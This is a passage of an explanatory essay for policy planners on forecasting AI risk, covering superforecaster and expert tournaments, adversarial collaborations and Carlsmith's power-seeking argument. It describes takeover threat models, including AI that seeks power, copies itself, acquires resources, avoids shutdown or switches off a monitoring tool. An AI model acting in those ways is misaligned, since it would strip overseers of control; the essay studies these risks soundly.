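But individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The questions favored these rules because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Planners should therefore plot the trend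 before asking for forecasts, and prefer a group's median to the opinion of its most impressive member.

### What a missing correlation can tell a planner

The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. On average, people who had forecast the near future well were about as worried about 2100 as people who had done badly.

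A planner therefore can't dismiss either the concerned camp or the sceptics as bad forecasters. But the result doesn't show that their estimates are equally good. Suppose twenty people in the river town predict next week's water level, and the most accurate are as divided as the least accurate over whether a four-metre flood will happen in the next fifty years. The council can't use their accuracy on next week's level to choose between the two sides. One side may still be badly wrong about the flood, so the council would need other evidence, such as old flood marks on the church.

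The result is also consistent with a modest link between skill and views on AI risk that 38 questions are too few to reveal. Suppose luck accounts for 60% of the variation in people's scores, and the true correlation is 0.25. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.25 × √0.4, or 0.16. With roughly 120 people answering, a correlation must reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

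The experts' better record on AI benchmarks doesn't settle the matter, because timing is only one part of a risk estimate:

P(AI catastrophe by 2100) ≈ P(very capable AI arrives in time) × P(catastrophe, if it does)

Forecasts of test scores bear mainly on the first part, the question of timing. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much of the gap timing explains. Hadshar reports that, among respondents, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. When they were asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. (AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the economy as much as that would.) The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it. Even if the superforecasters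 accepted the experts' view of timing, most of the disagreement would remain.

### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's forecasts ended in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In June 2025 the Institute launched a panel that answers new questions about AI roughly every month, so that researchers can track how views change and score forecasts as results come in. According to the paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the team invited experts policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Of those who took part, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry and 68 are economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Narayanan, the sceptic behind *AI as Normal Technology*,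 and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, are among the paper's authors.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of participation, and superforecasters receive $1,000. Both groups can also win accuracy prizes, under scoring rules that give people the best expected result when they report their true beliefs. Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for experts.

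The experts who responded to the survey differed from those who were invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. The team gave more weight to under-represented groups and less to over-represented ones, and its main results barely changed. However, this can't correct for differences within a group. If the laboratory staff who responded are more cautious than their colleagues, giving their answers more weight will still overstate how cautious laboratory staff are.

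### Where superforecasters have caught up

In the panel's first waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that this was still true in late 2025. The two groups' forecasts were close on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

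By the spring of 2026 this had changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey wave from April and May. It defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outdoes nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

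A planner could easily misread those years, which leave out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. An expert who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a median year of 2050 if it does arrive, puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%. For the same expert, the chance that AGI has arrived would pass 50% in the late 2050s.

On a shorter-range question, superforecasters also expected faster progress: they thought AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Both groups also forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. The superforecasters' average forecast rose by 0.39 points in nine months, about twice as much as the experts', but at 7.89 it was still slightly below the experts' 8.06.

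In the next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

These results show that superforecasters have caught up with experts on how fast AI will advance, but not that the two groups now agree about catastrophe. An event that kills a tenth of humanity kills about 16 million times as many people as one that kills 50, and a person can expect the smaller event while thinking the larger one almost impossible. The agreement on smaller disasters fits the pattern from 2022, when the gap between the groups was wider for extinction than for catastrophe.

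The same wave did ask about catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. Panellists gave separate answers for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The Institute's summary gives the median expert's answers:

| AI catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
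|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures can't show whether the two groups have moved closer, because they don't include the superforecasters' answers. They do show that "expert" meant something different in the two studies. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% by 2100 without assuming rapid progress, more than the panel's median expert gives when assuming it. That median expert would give about 6% overall if they thought slow and rapid progress equally likely and ignored everything in between. If progress were certain to be slow, the expert's 2% would almost match the 2.13% superforecasters gave in 2022.

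The tournament's AI figures came from about 30 specialists, while the panel has ten times as many experts, many of them economists or policy researchers. Some of the apparent convergence may come from comparing superforecasters with a less worried set of experts. The superforecasters are also a different sample, and they have been answering questions about AI every month for a year. The best test of whether the two groups have converged would be to ask the tournament's original participants the same questions again.

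### A question that experts could misread

To combine the two columns of that table into a single risk estimate, a planner needs the probability of rapid progress. The panel's first wave seemed to provide it, since the Institute originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match the rapid scenario.

The survey had asked something else, namely what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best match. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two answers can be. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose an expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% will choose it by mistake if it isn't. If p is the expert's own probability of rapid progress, the best answer to the survey question is

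0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

An expert who believes p is 23% should answer 36%, and one who answers 23% must believe p is about 4%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too, because the scenario descriptions were three and a half pages long.

The Institute corrected its paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended the format, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, so a direct question would be impossible to score, while the panel's votes can be counted. Karger added that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions. Both points are fair, and titotal accepts that the error does not undermine the rest of the paper. But the 23% figure can't be used as a probability of rapid progress. titotal suggests asking people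 for both their own probability and a prediction of the panel's vote, so that researchers still have a question they can score.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. Bouchard thought this was so optimistic that it might have pulled everyone's answers upwards. Other parts of the scenario have turned out too cautious. It assumed that scientific breakthroughs would still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories in 2030, but AI has already made major discoveries in mathematics. A planner who uses the conditional forecasts should remember that the real world may match neither description very well.

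### How the forecasts have fared since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, surveyed between 18 August and 15 September 2025, estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. The question was answered in September 2026, a year after the survey closed, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Its AI agents had found the proof, and a computer had checked it.

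The median expert was right that AI would probably solve one of these problems, but badly wrong about when. A 60% chance by the end of 2040 is about 6% per year if the yearly chance is constant. Forecasters were not much more hopeful shortly before it happened. Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance of it happening that year.

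Other forecasts missed in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with the predictions of several groups, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the panel's median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, but the best system had 94% by September 2026. Todd also reports that the median respondent to AI Impacts' 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054.

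Todd found that company leaders were the only group whose errors were mostly optimistic, and those errors were small. Readers who expected a leader's six-month prediction to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Todd also puts the real pace at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts he examined.

This comparison is useful but informal evidence. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he chose which predictions to compare. Company leaders often make loosely worded claims that are hard to score. They also see new systems early, which helps them predict the next few months but is much less useful for predicting the 2040s. The deadline for their most important prediction, human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, hasn't passed yet.

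Forecasters also got some things right. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Forecasts of test scores one year ahead also did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was again too low, by 20 percentage points.

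Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere keep producing forecasts that are too slow. Forecasts can be accurate on average and still be biased in one area. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied overall, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently biased. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think AI forecasting has a special problem. Many of the misses share a cause, the unexpectedly fast progress since 2024, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent misses would be. Adding a few years of extra progress to every forecast could overshoot if the pace slows.

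### Matching the record to the question

A planner should begin by splitting a broad question about AI risk into parts that different track records can inform. For example, the value of licensing only the largest AI models depends on how soon smaller models will have the same abilities, how quickly people will put them to use, and whether those abilities could lead to a catastrophe.

| Question | Relevant record | How to weigh the groups |
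|---|---|---|
| What AI will be able to do in a year or two | Scored forecasts about AI, and trend lines | Start from the trend, then give AI experts somewhat more weight |
| Effects on work and the economy in the next few years | Scored forecasts about adoption, jobs and growth | Weigh both groups about equally |
| When AGI will arrive | Short-range AI forecasts, as indirect evidence | Take early dates seriously and keep a wide range |
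| Whether AGI would cause a catastrophe | None | Keep both estimates and compare the reasons |

For the first question, "somewhat more weight" means perhaps two or three times as much, in line with the odds from the tournament's AI benchmarks. Even that may be too much now that the panel's superforecasters have revised their views, and a planner can check this every few months as new results come in. A planner should also use each person's record on AI where there is one, because a superforecaster who has followed AI closely may be a better guide than an economist who hasn't. Company leaders are worth listening to about upcoming releases, with some allowance for releases coming later than they predict.

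Waiting will hardly help answer the last question. The tournament's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. Suppose a planner gives the two medians equal credence and the century ends without a catastrophe. The superforecasters' median implied a 97.87% chance of that outcome and the experts' an 88% chance, so the planner's credence in the superforecasters would rise only from 50% to 53%. If a catastrophe did occur, it would come too late to be useful as evidence.

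The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the odds that the experts rather than the superforecasters are right about the speed of AI progress should rise ninefold; if he hasn't, they should barely change. Neither result would show how dangerous AGI is.

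## Putting opponents to work together on the disagreement

Nobody has a track record of predicting whether AGI would cause a catastrophe, so planners have to compare the two camps' reasons. One way to bring those reasons out is an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design and carry out together to find the source of their disagreement or settle it. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly and say in advance what evidence would change its own.

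The 0.12% and 20% figures come from a collaboration of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in 2024.

### Eight weeks, step by step

The Institute first recruited eleven people for each side. The sceptics had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and had impressed the organisers or their fellow participants with their reasoning. For the concerned side, the Institute wanted people likely to say more than 10%, and started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Three of the eleven turned out to have estimates of 10% or below.

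The sceptics read a set of writings on AI risk to prepare. Everyone then gave a probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 and explained their reasons. The opening medians were 0.10% for the sceptics and 25% for the other group.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator present. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main dispute. The rest of the debate took place on a private forum, where moderators intervened a few times when people became combative.

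The Institute mainly wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and the Institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

For each question, participants made two forecasts: how likely the event was, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the event happened. Together with a person's overall estimate, these determine the chance of catastrophe if the event does not happen:

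P(catastrophe if no event) = [P(catastrophe) − P(event) × P(catastrophe if event)] / [1 − P(event)]

The formula also exposes contradictions. If someone gives an event a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if that event happens, their overall estimate of catastrophe should be at least 5%. If it is 1%, the formula gives a negative probability. The Institute asked people to correct such answers, and eventually discarded 13 of 647 sets of forecasts as contradictory or implausible.

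Participants could revise their main estimate at any point, and at the end they filled in a survey about both sides' best arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

### What moved, and what didn't

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that fall came from the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said it was because politicians and the public had taken AI risk more seriously than expected after GPT-4 was released that spring. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, an outcome the study did not count as a catastrophe.

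Final estimates varied widely around the medians, from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned. The most worried sceptic was much closer to the least worried member of the concerned camp than to most sceptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement:

| Possible explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The two sides had not engaged with or understood each other | Moderate evidence against |
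| They expect different things to happen by 2030 | Explains only a small part |
| They expect different things in the longer run | Substantial evidence for |
| They have different worldviews that go beyond AI | Seems to be true, from informal observation |

The evidence that the two sides didn't simply misunderstand each other comes mostly from the final survey. When the concerned participants summarised the sceptics' case, they gave much the same arguments as the sceptics did: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics summarised the concerned side's case nearly as well, but Alex Lawsen, a participant, noticed that they had left out the first argument on that side's own list, that survival also requires many things to go right. The study first describes the evidence as "moderate", then as "strong" in its conclusion.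 "Moderate" seems right, since people can recite an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.

The longer-run explanation is based on a survey that one of the participants suggested. It asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: AI causing human extinction, reducing the population to less than half its 2023 level, or lowering typical well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
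|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to nearly 40% because each is the median answer to a separate question.)

The two camps' estimates of the risk over the next thousand years are fairly close. The concerned expect any trouble to come this century, while the sceptics spread the risk over the whole period. In the same survey, the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said never.

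The two groups agree less about the next thousand years than it seems, because the list of outcomes includes misery and mass death as well as extinction. The median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics. A planner can conclude that most of these sceptics don't regard AI as harmless, but not that they would support emergency measures now.

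### How much a crux is worth

A good crux has to be reasonably likely to happen and has to change people's estimates of the risk if it does, so a frightening event can be a poor one. If AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave these disasters only a 0.25% chance, so the sceptics expected to learn almost nothing from watching for them.

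Value of information combines these two requirements into one number. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is the original figure:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Anyone who expects their estimate to rise on average should raise it now. One sceptic had started with an estimate of one in 100 million. During a call, the sceptic realised there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that estimate, almost certainly upwards, and promptly multiplied it by ten.

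The second example is a sceptic at 1% who also sees a 20% chance of some event, this time a worrying one. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The average shift is less than one percentage point, compared with 7.5 points for the concerned participant. Because percentage points understate changes in small probabilities, the Institute used a logarithmic measure:

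VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

C is the crux event and U is the catastrophe. D(q, p) is the gain in expected accuracy from moving from p to q when q is the better-informed estimate. Accuracy here means the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what actually happened. With base-10 logarithms, the concerned participant's crux is worth

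0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

The Institute compared each crux with a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, the crystal ball is worth 0.244, and this crux provides about 5% of that information. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% has less left to learn, so the crystal ball is worth 0.0243. The sceptic's crux is worth 0.0023, or about 9.5% of that. These examples are typical of the best question the study found for each participant.

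The two camps' best questions were quite different. Among those due to resolve by 2030, each camp's top question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned camp's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI act as its makers intend, would halve their estimates. The median sceptic's estimate would not change at all if those researchers halved theirs.

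Six questions had no value as evidence about catastrophic risk to the median member of either camp. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030, and whether the government would require tests before AI systems are released. A planner who waits for strong growth figures before acting on catastrophic risk would therefore be relying on evidence that the typical member of either camp considers uninformative.

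### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people would be, on average, once they learned the answer to a question:

VOD = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C + P(not C) × disagreement if not C]

A positive value means that the two people should end up closer together, and a negative value means that they should end up further apart. With eleven people on each side, there were 121 possible pairs of opponents. For 49 of them, the best shared crux was a question about dangerous capabilities, which had a quick version and a longer one. Participants forecast whether ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan effectively how to copy themselves, can acquire resources, and can avoid being shut down "in the wild".

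The Institute worked through the result for a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find all three abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

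The method needs a single probability that evaluators will find the abilities, so it takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which comes to about 22%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the best shared crux would narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, leaving about 95% of it in place. They measure disagreement in logarithmic units, in which it shrinks by 5.35%, and then apply the same percentage reduction to the original gap in points.

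Blake hardly moves whatever the evaluators find, so the two get closer only if the evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. A positive finding would push them further apart. Yael doesn't expect to move towards Blake on average. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5% probability of a positive finding, but falls to about 20.9 using Blake's 15%. The gap is therefore expected to narrow only if we give some weight to Blake's view that the abilities are unlikely to appear.

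Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that finding, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant. These sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them where theory had not, but they didn't expect to see any.

No single question was likely to do much better. Events before 2030 provide limited evidence about the following 70 years, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Several surprises together might have a larger effect, but the study did not cover combinations.

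### The cruxes since 2023

The dangerous-capability question must resolve by 31 December 2030. It resolves "yes" only if an evaluator finds all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation of them. Partial evidence can easily mislead. A report that an AI agent had switched off a monitoring tool or obtained computing power without permission would be worrying, but it would not be enough.

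The meaning of the third ability is also somewhat unclear. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study pointed out that "avoid deactivation" could mean renting servers from several cloud companies and restarting any copy that someone shuts down, or it could mean breaking into secure computing clusters and running there unnoticed, which is far harder. Evaluators could find a model that can do the first years before they find one that can do the second, and the two camps could then disagree about whether the crux had resolved.

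Participants in the study also forecast whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous mathematics problems that included the Millennium Prize problems. AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 should count, though a panel makes the final decision under the study's rules. The sceptics had thought AI more likely to solve a listed problem than the concerned had, with medians of 20% and 10%.

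Whether AI solves one of the problems should make little difference to the main dispute. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't, while the median sceptic expected to put it at 0.12% and 0.10% respectively. Participants may not react as they predicted. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because governments had started paying attention.

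### A smaller study of faster AI research

In 2025, METR (formerly ARC Evals) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on a narrower dispute over whether AI that does AI research would greatly speed up progress, and what would follow if it did. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters made the same kind of conditional forecast, but they did not have to work together as opponents.

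The pilot measured progress by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, a model trained with twice the computing power, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration.

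| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

This condition removes most of the gap, almost entirely because the superforecasters change their forecasts. Neither group would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected that by 2027. METR suggests that performance on longer projects is a better sign that AI can automate research. For a planner, month-long projects are also a much better crux than anything the 2023 study found, at least on the question of speed.

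The groups remained far apart on the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close. Many experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

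The survey had only 18 people, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger one. The experts were also not typical of AI researchers. METR chose people with experience in machine-learning research or in forecasting AI progress, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. But the result fits the 2023 study, where the camps also disagreed much less about what AI will be able to do than about how much harm it will cause.

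### How far to trust the results

The 2023 study was small too. The Institute checked its ranking of cruxes by repeatedly drawing groups of eleven at random from the same participants, allowing repeats. A few questions stayed near the top for the concerned, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise. The conditional forecasts could also be unstable. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if AI disasters escalated was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% in the one-hour version of the question, so the disasters went from raising the group's estimate to lowering it.

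Recruiting through Open Philanthropy may have favoured concerned participants who shared the foundation's outlook. The foundation's researchers would also serve on the panels that settle several of the questions. The Institute consulted both sides about its interpretation of the results, but a sceptical government would probably want judges with no link to the funder.

The definition of catastrophe drew the most detailed criticism. The study counted only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in the comments on the online summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), that this covers only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he expects, because AI could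 seize power while the economy booms and many people survive.

Josh Rosenberg replied that the team's concerned advisers had expected the definition to capture enough of the risk, and that a broader question had produced a similar split. When participants estimated the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%. The camps therefore disagree about more than whether a few people would survive, but the broader question still leaves out Greenblatt's takeovers that kill far fewer people. Rosenberg agreed that future studies need a better definition. A planner who mainly fears permanent loss of control should not treat 0.12% and 20% as estimates of that risk.

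Commenters also debated what to make of the sceptics' refusal to change their estimates. David Mathers, a forecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, argued that a long, complicated argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade careful people after many hours. Lawsen replied that the Institute had picked these people because they disagreed with the argument, so their resistance is much weaker evidence than that of randomly chosen superforecasters. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the sceptics, thought it was still some evidence, because people who start with a low estimate could have raised it by a few points. Sanders is right that people selected for low estimates can still raise them, but the selection favours people who already had reasons to reject the argument. The concerned participants also mostly resisted the sceptics' arguments.

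### Commissioning a study like this

An institution should not pay for an adversarial collaboration in the hope of an agreed probability. After eight weeks of work, capable and mostly civil participants were still about 20 percentage points apart. They did list events that would change each camp's mind and popular indicators that would not, and they clarified where the camps already agree.

If the median hours were typical, participants in the 2023 study spent about 1,200 hours on it, and staff spent more time moderating some 35 calls and writing the questions. That is a modest amount of work for a government deciding whether to license AI developers, but too much for a foundation choosing between two small grants. A smaller survey like METR's, or a joint essay by a few opponents, may be enough when the dispute is narrow.

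The commissioning institution should first write down the decision it faces and the estimates that would change it, because a question with a high value of information may still not help it decide. Suppose an agency will extend licences from the largest AI models to smaller ones only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above 10%. If it agrees with the concerned participant that the risk is 25%, that participant's crux has a one-in-five chance of changing its decision, by lowering its estimate to 6.2%. If it agrees with the sceptic that the risk is 1%, the sceptic's crux can't change its decision, because it would raise the estimate to 3.37% at most. Yet the sceptic's crux had the higher value of information, at 9.5% of the crystal ball's value against 5% for the concerned participant's.

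Such a study is worth funding if some of the cruxes are likely to resolve while the institution can still change its plans. A ministry that reviews its AI rules every two years could use the answers at several reviews, but one that must sign a twenty-year contract next month will gain little from a question that resolves in 2030.

The institution can also avoid some weaknesses of the 2023 study. It should let each camp nominate participants, add some people whose estimates are near 5%, and appoint judges whom both camps accept. It should ask separately about extinction, mass death and permanent loss of control. Participants should spend at least an hour on each of a few important questions, state what they would believe if the event happened and if it did not, and consider some combinations of events. Before the forecasting starts, both camps should agree on whether several borderline cases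 would count, such as a model that copies itself across rented servers but could not break into a secure cluster.

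## Finding out why the disagreement persists

The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration spent 80 hours on the question and barely changed their risk estimate, so a lack of discussion can't be the main cause of the disagreement. Planners need to find the cause because it determines which remedies are worth trying. Better wording can resolve a disagreement caused by a vague question, but it won't help two people who draw opposite conclusions from the same news.

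### Moderate differences, multiplied

Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the overall risk at 0.7⁶, or 11.8%, while someone who gives each step 30% puts it at 0.3⁶, or 0.07%. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 160, even though neither person holds an extreme view about any single step.

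The best-known argument of this kind comes from Joe Carlsmith, who wrote it as a researcher at Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) concerns AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises, with a deadline of 2070. Open Philanthropy later paid for superforecasters at the company Good Judgment to do the same, and Carlsmith compared the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

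| Premise, assuming those above it are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
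| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. The whole gap comes from the last three, with the largest part from the fifth, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs. Arguments that powerful AI is coming, or that it will be hard to align, would support claims these superforecasters already think likely. They mostly doubt that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent defeat for humanity.

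The dispute over the sixth premise is about values, namely whether people could have a good future without being in charge. Carlsmith regards this as largely a matter of philosophy, and no forecasting record shows who is right. If a planner leaves the premise out and asks only about permanent loss of power, the estimates become 5.4% and 0.5%. The gap shrinks from 25-fold to tenfold without anyone changing their mind about what will happen.

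Carlsmith doesn't treat the 5% as precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose own estimate was at least 77%, thinks the method itself produces low numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.5% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives an example from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver assigned a 50% chance to each of six hurdles and so gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican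 nomination. Trump won, probably because the hurdles were correlated, so a candidate strong enough to clear the early ones was likely to clear the rest.

Correlation matters a good deal here. Suppose the person who averages 70% per step thinks institutions are equally likely to be careless, which makes every step 90% likely, or careful, which makes every step 50% likely. The chance of all six is then

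½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.5⁶ = 27%

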